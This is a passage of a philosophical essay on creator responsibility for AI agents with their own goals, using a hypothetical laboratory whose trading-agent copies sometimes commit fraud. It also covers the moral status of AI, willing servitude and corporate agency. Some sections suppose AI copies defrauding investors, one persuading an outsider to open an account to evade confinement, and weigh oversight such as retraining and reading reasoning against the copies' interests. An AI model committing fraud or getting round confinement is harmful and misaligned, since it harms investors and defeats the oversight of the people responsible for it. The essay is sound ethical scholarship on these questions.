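Nearly all of this debate is about Ernie, but Diana's responsibility is much easier to judge. King points out that a manipulator is responsible for at least some of the facts, whereas under ordinary determinism nobody need be responsible for the background conditions. If the soft-line reply is right, Ernie is innocent and Diana is the only candidate for blame. If the hard-line reply is right, Ernie is a murderer, but Diana still arranged the murder, and his guilt does not reduce hers, for the reasons given earlier against treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided.

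The thirty-year delay doesn't excuse Diana. David Hume, setting out an objection to his own view of free will, observed that a man who lights the fuse of a mine is answerable for what follows, whether the fuse is long or short. Ernie's careful deliberation doesn't excuse her either, since she chose the atoms so that his deliberation would lead him to murder.

Few real creators are in Diana's position, because she chose Ernie's act and was certain it would happen. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, uses her certainty in a different argument. In his version, Diana wants Ernie to tell a lie but says she has left it up to him. As the moment approaches, Ernie is torn, but Diana is calm. Todd takes her calm as evidence that Ernie is not free to tell the truth, because if she had left it up to him, she would have taken a risk and ought to be nervous.

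The trading laboratory's nervousness is justified, but it doesn't show that its copies are free. Todd adds that if Diana forgot what she had calculated, she would start to worry without Ernie becoming any freer. The laboratory may be in the same position. National Catholic Reporter's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* describes the behavior of self-driving taxis as dictated by their code and sensor data, even if observers struggle to predict it. A creator who says "we could not have known what it would choose" is describing its own ignorance, and the agent may still have had no real alternative.

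### Choosing the act, the goal, or neither

Suppose Diana designs one trader who is certain to commit a particular fraud this year. A brokerage trains 200 traders with the fixed goal of earning as much as they lawfully can, and each has the 0.1% annual risk assumed earlier for such agents. The laboratory releases its 200 copies as before, each with a 1% risk.

| Creator | What it settled in advance | Did it intend a fraud? | Frauds it expected in the first year |
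|---|---|---|---|
| Diana | The act | Yes | 1 |
| The brokerage | The goal | No | 0.2 |
| The laboratory | Only that the copies would choose | No | 2 |

Diana is the worst of the three because she aimed at the harm. But the laboratory, which wanted no fraud, expected twice as many frauds as she did and ten times as many as the brokerage did. So when a creator decides less of what its agent will do, it is harder to accuse the creator of intending harm, but the charge of knowingly taking a risk may become more serious.

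The risk doesn't have to rise in this way. If the brokerage had told its traders to make money by any means, the risk might have been 5% each, and it should have expected ten frauds. It would also have had trouble treating those frauds as foreign to its purposes, since cheating is an obvious way to do what it asked. How safe it is to fix a goal therefore depends on the goal. But a brokerage that fixes a goal can at least consider where that goal is likely to lead, while the laboratory would have to do this for every goal a copy might adopt, including goals nobody has thought of.

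This supports a limited version of the claim that building an agent with its own goals raises its creator's accountability. Leaving an agent's goals open is less bad than designing it to do harm, but it can be worse than giving it a decent goal and keeping it to that goal.

### An engineered history

If Diana's design makes Ernie innocent, perhaps engineering does the same for every artificial agent. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that it does in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will build it. Hakli and Mäkelä grant robots all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their own values, but claim that the robots would still not be responsible because of how they got those capacities.

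They rely on another of Mele's stories. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and endorses her new values whenever she reflects on them. The two women are alike in every relevant psychological respect, yet Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

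Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Mele addresses this kind of case with the example of a devil who creates an agent with certain attitudes already in place. He counts those attitudes as *compelled* if the agent can't get rid of them and didn't itself bring about that inability. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. They argue that learning from experience doesn't change this, because a robot without some built-in objective, such as a reward to maximise, would have no motive to do anything, including learn. That objective then guides everything the robot learns, and the robot can't get rid of it. They returned to the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

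An agent that revises its own goals is a hard case for this view, and Hakli and Mäkelä describe a human version. A tyrannical soldier brings up his son to share his values, and the son becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, the son grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether one could even imagine this story about a robot. But if Totschnig is right that an AI could change its final goal, then an AI that did so was able to shed the goal it gave up, so by Mele's test that goal was not compelled.

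Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that some other built-in attitude must have driven the change. That is probably true, but the mercenary did not choose his capacity to be troubled by bloodshed either. They say the kind of influence is what matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to an ordinary upbringing. But they also say the influence need not come from an agent. Then the drives evolution gave people, many of which nobody can shed, would seem to be compelled too, and people would fail the test along with robots. To avoid this, it seems they must require the influence to come from a designer.

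The reward used in training is also probably not an attitude of the trained agent. It is part of the training procedure, and the agent may learn to pursue something else. The coin-collecting agent, for example, learned a goal that its engineers caused but did not choose.

However, revising its goals is not enough to make an agent's choices its own. Diana could have designed Ernie to be a pacifist until he was twenty-nine and then, after sincere reflection, to change his mind and kill. He would have revised his goals, but at the time she had chosen. Whether the choices are the agent's own seems to depend on how far its maker determined the outcome of the revision.

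Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Gudmunsen's earlier thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, gives a test for which ones can be. An act is not an agent's own if its *causal source* is something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor whose connection with the act holds up best when other circumstances vary. Diana's plan clearly counts as the source of the murder Ernie commits, because in different circumstances she would have picked different atoms to get the same result. The laboratory's training is a much weaker candidate, since 99 of 100 copies with the same training go a year without serious fraud. Gudmunsen concludes in the thesis that most design undermines autonomy, but that an agent whose acts had their source in random or evolutionary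 processes could avoid this.

That result is a problem for a creator who hopes to shift blame to the agent. To make the agent a better candidate for responsibility, the creator has to determine less about how it turns out, which usually means exposing other people to more risk.

### Whether a creator may blame its creature

Even if a copy deserves blame for its fraud, the laboratory may not be entitled to blame it. Philosophers call this entitlement *standing*. In *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, Todd starts from two ways to lose standing that the philosopher G. A. Cohen described. One is hypocrisy, as when a man complains that a friend skipped the club last night, though he skipped it twice himself last week. The other is involvement, as when a commander condemns a soldier for doing what the commander ordered.

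It would be strange for Diana to condemn Ernie, whom she designed. In an earlier paper, *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Todd argued that the best explanation is that Ernie isn't responsible, which would make compatibilism false. King replies that in that case nobody could fairly blame Ernie, yet blaming him seems strange only when his designer does it. King thinks Diana is too closely implicated to complain. He compares her to Charlie, who takes his dieting friend Linus to dinner next door to an ice cream shop and then scolds him for having a scoop. Charlie may have done nothing wrong in choosing the restaurant, and Linus may be wholly to blame for breaking his diet, but Charlie is in no position to scold him.

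Someone who supplies the means for a wrong can sometimes still blame the wrongdoer. King imagines that Franklin lends Lucy a rifle and she shoots someone. Franklin can still blame her if she lied about why she wanted it, but not if he had every reason to expect the shooting. The laboratory falls between these cases, like someone who lends rifles to 200 people, trusts each of them individually, and expects two shootings.

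Todd doubts that involvement alone ever removes someone's standing to blame. He describes two commanders in a Nazi death camp who give a guard, Thomas, the same order: check the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. Steffen wants the prisoners caught. Jonas secretly opposes the regime and gives the order to protect his cover, picking Thomas because he thinks him the most likely to show mercy. Thomas sounds the alarm and the prisoners die. Jonas can blame him but Steffen can't, although both gave the order. Todd concludes that people lose standing when their involvement reveals that they aren't committed to the values they appeal to. A creator that leaves its creatures free and risks their behaving badly can therefore keep its standing, even if it was wrong to create them.

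Capes, in *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*, puts more weight on intention. In one example, gangsters have kidnapped Jen's children and will release them only if she gets someone to hit her in anger. Jen, a psychologist, insults a sensitive patient, George, until he slaps her. Even if George deserves some blame, Jen can't in good faith condemn an act she wanted and did everything she could to bring about. Capes contrasts her with a parent who makes the children attend a family gathering, knowing they will probably be rude. The parent foresaw the rudeness but did not want it, and is entitled to tell them off.

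On Capes's view, Diana has no standing to blame Ernie, but the laboratory probably keeps its standing to blame the copy. On Todd's view, whether it does depends on what the release revealed about the laboratory. Pereboom raised a version of this problem for God: if God could have given everyone better dispositions, his expressions of frustration with people's worst behaviour would seem suspect. Todd replies that someone can fail to prevent a wrong without condoning it. If a terrorist threatens to kill twenty people unless Nigel kills five, Nigel can refuse and still blame the terrorist for killing the twenty. But Nigel has a powerful reason to refuse. If another year of training would have cut the copies' risk to 0.1%, and the laboratory skipped it to save money, its indignation about dishonest trading would be hard to take seriously.

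Even if the laboratory has standing to blame the copy, that does little to defend the laboratory. On Todd's account, a creator can be entitled to criticise its creatures and still have done wrong by making them. A creature can also be at fault even if its creator has lost the standing to blame it. The defrauded investors can blame both the copy and the laboratory, whatever the two say about each other.

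### The free will defence

The oldest version of the problem concerns God. If a perfectly good and all-powerful being made people, and people do terrible things, the wrongs seem to be God's responsibility. The traditional answer is that God gave people free will and the wrongs are theirs. Alvin Plantinga gave this *free will defence* its best-known modern form in the 1970s. It goes roughly as follows:

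1. A world with free creatures who do more good than evil is more valuable than a world with no free creatures.
2. God can create free creatures but can't make them do only what is right, because then they would not be doing it freely.
3. So to create creatures capable of moral good, God must create creatures capable of moral evil.
4. Some of them did evil, and this counts against neither God's power nor God's goodness.

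J. L. Mackie had already attacked the second premise in 1955. He argued that if a person can freely choose the good on one occasion, a person could without contradiction freely choose it on every occasion, so an all-powerful God could have made only people who always do. Plantinga granted that such people are possible but denied that God must be able to create them. What people would freely do is up to them, and perhaps every person God could have created would have gone wrong at least once. Mackie replied in 1982 that it is hard to see how such facts about people could have limited an all-powerful God before any people existed.

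The dispute depends largely on what freedom is. As Capes notes, if free will is compatible with determinism, God could have left everyone free and still ensured that nobody ever sinned. Plantinga's second premise therefore requires a kind of freedom that determinism rules out.

A laboratory can use part of this defence. If it works, someone can knowingly create a being that will do wrong without being the one who commits it, which fits the earlier distinction between releasing a copy and committing fraud. But the laboratory can't rely on the second premise. If its copies are deterministic software, they lack the kind of freedom the premise requires, and the defence doesn't apply to them. If a freedom compatible with determinism is enough, then Mackie is right that agents could choose freely and always choose well. The laboratory's only obstacle is that it doesn't know how to build such agents,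 and it could have waited until somebody did.

The laboratory can't easily use the first premise either. Plantinga was answering the charge that belief in God is self-contradictory, so he only needed to show that his premises *might* all be true together. The laboratory's critics accuse it of recklessness, and to defend the risk as justified, it must show that the benefits were actually likely. The value of moral goodness in the universe is little evidence that letting trading software choose its own goals is valuable.

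The third step also fails, because the laboratory had more options than creating free agents or creating none. It could have let the copies form whatever aims they liked but given them very little money to pursue those aims. It could also freeze a copy's account halfway through a fraud, which would protect the investors without making the copy's choice any less free.

In Plantinga's story, the human victims of wrongdoing are also free, so they share in the good that is supposed to justify the risk. But the investors harmed by the copies gain nothing from the copies' freedom to choose their own aims.

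## What a creator owes to, and for, a being with interests of its own

The laboratory may be able to wrong the copies as well as the investors. If the copies can suffer, or if it matters to them in some other way how their lives go, they are *moral patients*, beings that others can wrong. A moral patient need not be a moral agent, a being that can do wrong. A baby, for example, is only a moral patient. So the laboratory could have a duty to look after 200 copies that can't be blamed for anything they do.

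### Why making someone creates duties

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a robot that thinks and feels as a human being does. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After two years, its owner decides to end its life and spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner tells it to be grateful for the time it has had. By the owner's reasoning, a creature whose life was worth having can't complain when its maker ends that life. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who give their son eight happy years and then kill him painlessly so that they can afford a boat. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't make the killing acceptable.

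They conclude that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers with the same kind of mind, for two reasons. The maker decided to create the creature, which they think is about as serious and irrevocable as deciding to have a child. The maker also usually chose some of its features, perhaps including how happy it normally feels. So the maker has to support the creature, or send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life, and must not give it features that doom it to misery. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, make a similar claim about artificial life-forms and suggest that people might owe some of them what an owner owes a pet.

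Even if parents have special duties only because every child needs somebody and societies have settled on the parents, a society that gave new machines to some other guardian would change who cares for them more than who ought to pay for their care. A father who has left home, for example, still ought to support his child financially.

At $10 a month each, running 200 copies would cost $24,000 a year, which a laboratory could easily afford. Running 200 million would cost $24 billion. Unlike a couple having children, a laboratory could take on more dependants in an afternoon than it could ever support. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that copying might make each loss less serious. If one being splits into five and somebody kills one of the five ten minutes later, that seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being with no duplicates. But giving the copies independent goals makes each one harder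 to replace, because copies that form their own aims don't stay duplicates for long. After a year, one wants a shipping line and another wants to study timber, and restarting the original would bring back neither.

### Existence without consent

In a 1999 article about human children, *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that creating someone can call for an apology even if the creator then does everything right. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to drag him from a burning car, because that saves him from something worse. But suppose a rich man flies over an island whose people he can't contact and drops gold cubes worth $5 million each. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks an islander's arm. Although the islander may well be better off on balance, Shiffrin thinks the rich man wronged him,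 because people shouldn't injure others without their consent merely to give them a benefit.

In her view, creating a person is more like dropping the gold than like the rescue, because nobody suffers by never existing, while everyone who exists faces pain, hard choices and death without having agreed to it. She thought having children was morally mixed, though not always wrong, and that parents can owe a child something for life's burdens even when the child's life is worth living.

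If she is right, the laboratory can't defend itself by saying that its copies are glad to exist. They couldn't consent beforehand, and if the laboratory trained them to be glad, it more or less determined their answer. The principle may be too strict, though, since parents make children practise the piano, which is unpleasant and doesn't save them from any harm. Unlike a parent, the laboratory might also be able to leave out many of the burdens, which makes creation easier to justify if it does and harder if it doesn't.

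### Bryson's argument for not making moral patients

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also starts from the fact that people are the authors of their machines, but she draws the opposite conclusion. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people own robots and decide, directly or indirectly, what goals they have, so robots should remain tools and people should remain responsible for them. (She later regretted the title. Her point was that there should be nobody there to enslave.) *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018) develops the argument, which goes roughly like this:

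1. Whether an artefact is a moral patient depends on choices that people make, both in designing it and in deciding what their ethics will cover.
2. A machine that was a moral patient could suffer, and its interests would compete with those of people.
3. Nobody has to build one.
4. So makers ought not to, and they should go on answering for the machines they do build.

In her words, people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". If the laboratory followed this rule, it would not have to weigh obligations to its AI against obligations to the public, because it would have none to its AI.

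The first premise is the doubtful one. Bryson treats ethics as the behaviour that maintains a society, so she thinks a society can decide whom to include. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold instead that moral status depends on a being's psychological and social properties. If a copy is in agony, it is hard to see how excluding it from society's ethics would make the agony unimportant. Slave-owning societies maintained themselves for centuries, so behaviour that maintains a society can still be wrong.

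The design half of the premise has a different problem because makers may not know what they are making. A laboratory could set out to build a tool and get something that suffers, and Bryson's advice would then come too late. Makers have no settled answer to consult, and Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, expect experts to go on disagreeing about both consciousness and the basis of moral status. If people treat a machine of uncertain moral status as a person, they might let five human beings die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, but if they don't, they might be keeping slaves. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, calls this choice catastrophic and thinks it might arise soon.

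Schwitzgebel and Garza propose the *Design Policy of the Excluded Middle*, under which makers should not create an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral consideration as a human being. Bryson agrees about these doubtful cases. She would also avoid creating AIs that clearly would deserve that consideration, but Schwitzgebel and Garza would allow it on conditions.

Both positions count against the laboratory. Rights-based moral theories tend to emphasize the ability to make autonomous choices and to care about one's own long-term future. A laboratory that trains agents to form their own long-term aims is working towards at least part of that ability. The copies may still feel nothing, and Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that a being without even the potential for conscious experience lacks human-like rights. But the more the training succeeds, the less confident anyone can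 be that the copies are only tools.

### Willing servants

The laboratory might give the copies a fixed goal after all, and make sure they enjoy pursuing it. Petersen defends this approach in *The ethics of robot servitude*, where he argues that it can be permissible to design robots as intelligent as people to want to serve human ends. On his view, as Schwitzgebel and Garza present it, a robot that enjoys its work, and would still want to do it after careful reflection, is in much the same position as a person who likes washing dishes and is glad of the job.

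Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the example of a cow, borrowed from Douglas Adams, that walks up to a restaurant table, recommends its rump and looks forward to being eaten. They think the cow doesn't respect itself enough, since it treats its life as worth less than someone's dinner, and they blame its creators rather than the cow. They also imagine a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who would gladly die to remove a 1% chance of his owner's death and agrees with the owner's politics, whatever they are. He can't think independently about what to value, so if the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, Robo-Jeeves must too.

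Schwitzgebel and Garza find the case of Sun Probe harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first thought is to dive into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. It dies in ecstasy, believing that it chose freely. The mission is worthwhile and the probe isn't subordinate to anybody in particular, so the problem isn't obviously a lack of self-respect. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, slowly decides to become a solar scientist, and eventually makes the same dive for the same reasons. They think Second Probe's choice is more its own. They therefore propose that an AI with a human-like capacity to reflect on its values should have time and opportunity to explore other values and perhaps change its own.

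A defender of Petersen could answer that humans are stuck with many of their evolved drives too. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask only for an "appropriate" opportunity, which leaves much open. But human drives didn't evolve to provide anyone with cheap labour, and Schwitzgebel and Garza worry most about fixed values that sacrifice the creature for its maker's benefit.

Critics disagree about what makes designing a willing servant wrong. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski concedes that on some accounts a designed servant could be fully autonomous, but thinks that anyone who builds one displays the vice of manipulativeness. The maker is then open to criticism even if the servant has no grounds for complaint. Maciej Musiał has asked whether people could design any artificial person, servant or not, without being manipulative. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AIs with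 moral status to be willing servants does violate their autonomy.

The brokerage described earlier, whose traders have a fixed, lawful goal, is an example. If those traders are moral patients who can't question their purpose, the brokerage has made 200 willing servants. Its investors face a tenth as many frauds as the laboratory's investors, but if the critics are right, the brokerage made them safer by wronging its traders.

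### Freedom for the creature, safety for everyone else

A creator that keeps its agents under control so that it can answer to the public may thus wrong the agents, and a creator that frees them for their own sake exposes other people to what they do. Some restraints are much worse for the agent than others:

| Restraint | What the public gains | What the copy loses |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on its account | Smaller losses from any one fraud | Money to pursue its aims |
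| Human approval of every order | A chance to stop frauds that a reviewer can recognise | The power to act alone |
| Constant reading of its reasoning | Early warning | Any privacy of thought |
| Retraining that changes its values | Possibly an end to the danger | Perhaps everything it had come to care about |

The first two rows involve less conflict than one might expect. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask that an AI have an opportunity to explore values, and a copy can do that without access to other people's savings. Free adults have no right to a trading account holding someone else's money either. A laboratory that says it had to give the copies real accounts out of respect for their freedom confuses the freedom to form aims with the power to carry them out.

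The last two rows are harder. With a 1% annual risk, about 19 of the 200 copies will have committed a fraud within ten years, and nobody can predict which ones. Retraining all the others after the first fraud seems like sensible maintenance if the copies are only software, but if they are moral patients, it mostly changes the minds of individuals who have done nothing wrong and never would have.

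After years of honest reflection, a copy might come to believe that deceiving investors is permissible, without having acted on that belief. People would refuse to employ a man with that opinion as a broker, but they wouldn't operate on his brain. The laboratory could likewise take away the copy's account and leave its opinion alone. This works only while the laboratory can keep the copy away from other people's money. If the copy were clever enough to talk an outsider into opening an account for it, confinement or retraining might be the only options left.

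Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that an AI whose final values nobody can predict might be less useful and much more dangerous to human beings. They therefore think it may be wise never to create an AI sophisticated enough to deserve freedom.

The conflict doesn't excuse the laboratory. A man who has promised the same house to two families can't use one promise to excuse breaking the other. The investors didn't agree to the risk and the copies didn't agree to exist, so the laboratory should bear the burden of the conflict before either of them does, by releasing fewer copies, paying for closer supervision or insuring the accounts. This is a reason to think that independence adds to a creator's accountability, even if the copies can also be blamed for what they do.

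### How parents are released, and whether a manufacturer could be

Parents carry a heavy responsibility for their children before they lose it. This matters when creators compare themselves to parents to disclaim responsibility, as Sparrow did on behalf of weapons programmers.

Parents supervise young children and answer for failures of care. English common law doesn't make them liable for a child's wrongs just because they are the parents, but it can make them pay for their own carelessness, such as leaving an air rifle where a ten-year-old can get at it. French law is stricter and makes them pay for damage done by a minor child who lives with them, even without proof that they were at fault. Supervision relaxes as the child grows. It would be negligent to leave a four-year-old alone with a hot stove, but a sixteen-year-old doesn't need watching. Hardly anyone thinks parents should pay for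 a burglary committed by their thirty-year-old son.

Parents often remain guardians for life if their child never becomes able to look after himself, so time alone doesn't release them from responsibility. One thing that does release them is the child's capacity to understand and control his actions. There is usually good evidence of that capacity, because children develop along familiar lines and teachers and neighbours have watched them for eighteen years.

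A manufacturer would have more trouble showing this. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that the comparison with parents fails if an AI has mature judgement from the start. Such an AI would also have no childhood in which to supervise it. The laboratory could impose one by starting each copy with a small account and enlarging it as the copy's honest record grew. But a clean record is weak evidence when the risk is low. A copy with a 1% annual risk of fraud has about a 90% chance of ten honest years, and a copy with a 0.1% risk has a 99% chance. The record of a whole batch is stronger evidence. A year without fraud in a group of 200 is about six times as likely with the lower risk as with the higher one (82% against 13%). This assumes that the copies are alike and go wrong independently, and they become less alike as their aims diverge.

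*Social recognition* also releases parents from responsibility for what their children do. In most countries, people can sign their own contracts at eighteen, and anyone they harm sues them rather than their parents. A laboratory can't release itself by announcing that its copies have grown up, just as parents can't by announcing that a six-year-old has. Other people have to agree, including those who would bear the losses, and they have little reason to agree if the copy couldn't pay for the harm it did.

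The remaining fact is that parents have *no control over the child's design*. They pass on their genes at random, and schools, friends and luck also shape the child. If a couple picked their son's temperament from a catalogue and chose one with a higher risk of violence because it came with charm, people would hold his violence against them even if he was thirty when he committed it. *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences* (Chopra, 2015) quotes Schwitzgebel as saying that if an AI he made wants things that are bad for it, he is probably partly to blame, and has to do some mitigation that he wouldn't owe to a fellow human being. The same would seem to apply if it wants things that are bad for others. Leaving the copies' dispositions to chance wouldn't put the laboratory in a parent's position, because the laboratory would have had a choice.

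Parents take a similar risk, which is a difficulty for critics of the laboratory. Some children grow up to commit serious crimes, and the lifetime chance may well be more than 1%, yet people don't consider it reckless to have a child. But prospective parents can do little to lower the chance, while the laboratory could have cut its copies' risk to a tenth with another year of work. Everyone was also once a child, and so has benefited from other people's willingness to accept the risk. The investors had not benefited from anyone's earlier willingness to release trading software.

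A manufacturer might therefore gradually earn release from its duty to supervise, if other people agree, but it would still have to answer for the design.

### Moral entanglement

Parents aren't completely released either. Goetze (2022) points out in *Mind the Gap* that when a grown man commits a violent crime, people expect his parents to apologise, try to explain him, or show something like remorse. Unless they were estranged from him, it would seem strange if they just condemned him as anyone else might. The expectation is much stronger for a small child. If a boy pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap at a family dinner, his parents should apologise and help clean up, even though they did nothing wrong.

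Goetze explains this by *moral entanglement*, which exists when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another being's begins. The boy acts for himself, but his parents' past choices partly shape what he does. Entanglement gives them a reason to take on some of the duties they would have had if they had spilled the gravy themselves. It ranges from weak cases, which give only some reason to take responsibility, to strong ones, which make doing so an obligation.

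Goetze thinks the people who build autonomous systems are entangled with them in two ways. They chose the training data and rewards and decided when training was finished, so their intentions are still present in what the system does. They are also best placed to anticipate harm and correct it. If an autonomous drone kills a child, Goetze holds that its developers should apologise, offer compensation, explain what happened and change the system, or perhaps give up military work, even if nobody is to blame.

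This is close to Kiener's strict answerability but is broader, since it also covers a citizen who feels ashamed of war crimes she played no part in.

Goetze's account of entanglement is difficult to apply to creators. It makes the strength of an entanglement depend on how important the connection is to someone's identity, which is plausible for a mother. But it would also mean that a company that made millions of agents and cared about none of them had less to answer for than a company that was proud of each one. Goetze's appeal to the professional's role helps here, because an engineer has that role whether or not she cares about it.

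The other difficulty gives the removal claim some support. If entanglement comes from a blurred boundary, it should weaken as the boundary gets clearer. The laboratory decided only that the copies would make their own choices, so its agency is less involved in the fraud than the brokerage's would be. Independence may therefore reduce a creator's reason to answer for harms that were not its fault. But if the laboratory was reckless to release the copies, it owes the investors an apology and their money because it was at fault, whether or not it is entangled with what the copies did.

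Entanglement also lets makers take some credit for what their creations do, as parents do for their children. But a laboratory that advertises its copies' best trades has admitted its connection to them, so it will find it hard to disown their worst trades.

### Whether rights for AI would hide the people behind it

If people came to see the copies as beings with rights, they might stop looking for whoever made them. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at a meeting of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. AFP's report of the speech (2026) says he wanted the people who develop AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*,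 quotes the first of his five points, that AI's future depends on human choices and that people must "when necessary, reject its applications". Bryson would agree with most of this.

Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026 argued that people can't transfer moral responsibility to automated systems, however sophisticated, according to Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*. That seems right for any system that can't understand what it does. It is harder to defend for an agent that understands right and wrong as well as any adult, though philosophers dispute whether a machine could ever be such an agent.

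A laboratory could obscure its responsibility whether or not this question is settled. It might tell the investors to take their complaint to the copy, on the grounds that the copy is now a person. It might also use the copy's rights to protect itself, for example by citing the copy's privacy when it refuses to show the investors the record of how the copy planned the fraud.

A being can have moral status while somebody else is liable for what it does. Children have rights, and their parents still apologise for the damage they cause. Employees have the same rights as other adults, and the law commonly makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If Schwitzgebel and Garza are right, recognising the copies as moral patients gives the laboratory more to answer for, because it then has duties to the copies as well as to the investors.

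Legal personhood threatens a creator's accountability more than moral status does. A commenter on *the stakes of ai moral status*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the two are separate questions, though anyone who wants to protect such beings will have to deal with both. A rule against tormenting the copies or deleting them on a whim would not help the laboratory avoid liability, but a rule that lets the investors sue the copy might, if it also stopped them from suing the laboratory. Lawmakers could adopt the first rule without the second, or adopt both and keep the laboratory liable. Privacy need not protect the laboratory either. Employees have some right to privacy, but courts still order companies to hand over employees' emails in fraud cases.

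## What corporations show about founding an agent that acts for itself

People were founding companies, which are agents with their own aims, long before anyone could train an AI. A company can own property, sign contracts, go to court and outlive everyone who set it up. Its founders create it on purpose, yet they usually don't pay for the harm it does. Companies therefore seem to support the claim that building an agent with its own goals removes its creator's accountability, at least for liability.

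Companies also matter to the trading-agent case because the laboratory is presumably a company itself. Anyone who says that "the laboratory" knew the risk, or deserves blame for taking it, assumes that an organisation can know things or deserve blame, when perhaps only the people in it can.

### A release that most of the directors oppose

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend that assumption in *Group Agency* (2011). They call an organisation a *group agent* if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them as a unit. They use a puzzle about voting, the *discursive dilemma*, to answer the objection that a company's beliefs are only a summary of its members' beliefs.

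Suppose the laboratory has three directors, who agree that it should release the copies if, and only if, the risk of fraud is tolerable and independent goals would bring large benefits. They vote as follows:

| | Is the risk tolerable? | Are the benefits large? | Should the laboratory release the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brook | Yes | No | No |
| Castro | No | Yes | No |
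| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a board that adopted all three majority views would hold that both conditions for release are met and yet that it should not release.

The board can avoid this by voting only on the last question and keeping the copies switched off, but then it can't give a regulator any reason for the decision that a majority accepts. Or it can vote on the two conditions and accept what follows. The laboratory's view is then that it should release the copies, even though two of its three directors disagree. With three conditions, the board can end up releasing copies that all three directors wanted to keep switched off, because if each director rejects a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one. Pettit gives an example of this kind, in which workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure.

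List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are connected in this way, no voting rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of views from each member, count the members equally, treat every question alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A board that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up one of the other requirements. Usually it stops treating every question alike and lets its answers to some questions settle others.

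List and Pettit argue that nobody can work out the company's position on a question by counting how many directors hold it. This doesn't prove that a company has a mind. They could agree with a sceptic that the boardroom contains only three people and a procedure.

### When the company itself is to blame

List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions. It must face a choice that matters morally. It must be able to understand and get evidence about what is good or bad in its options. And it must control which option it takes. A laboratory whose board discussed a 1% risk of fraud clearly meets the first condition and probably the second.

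The third is harder, because a company can act only through people. List and Pettit compare this to a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. One molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it more or less inevitable that some molecule would. A company can similarly arrange things so that one employee or another will carry out its decision, while each employee still controls his own actions. The comparison also fits the release of the 200 copies, which made a fraud likely without settling which copy would commit it.

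In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit argued that failing to hold groups responsible would be dangerous as well as mistaken. When a harm results from many small failures, each person may have a fair excuse. If the group can't be blamed either, people who want to do something harmful have a reason to incorporate first. He discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed because the prosecution could not show that any one person senior enough for their conduct to count as the company's had been reckless.

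Pettit argues for adding a responsible party, so applying his argument to AI would not excuse an agent's creator. He and List hold that individuals also answer for their own part, whether they designed the organisation, went along with its decision or carried it out. Brook voted against the release, but he also accepted the voting procedure and stayed on the board. If blaming the copy meant that the laboratory no longer had to answer, people would have a reason to build agents to escape blame, which is the incentive that worried Pettit.

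List extended the comparison to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, so he tentatively concluded that an AI could, like a company, be a responsible moral agent with limited rights. He did not think this settled who should answer for the AI systems people actually use. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them moral agents, somebody has formally accepted liability, or both. The trading copies have not been shown to be moral agents, so on List's proposal the laboratory would need to arrange for somebody to accept liability before releasing them.

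The comparison also raises a problem for people who deny that machines can be blamed. If blame requires feeling, as Véliz argued, then the ferry company could not be blamed either, since it felt nothing beyond what its staff felt. Someone can consistently accept that conclusion, but they then need another answer to Pettit's worry about incentives.

### Founders, owners and directors

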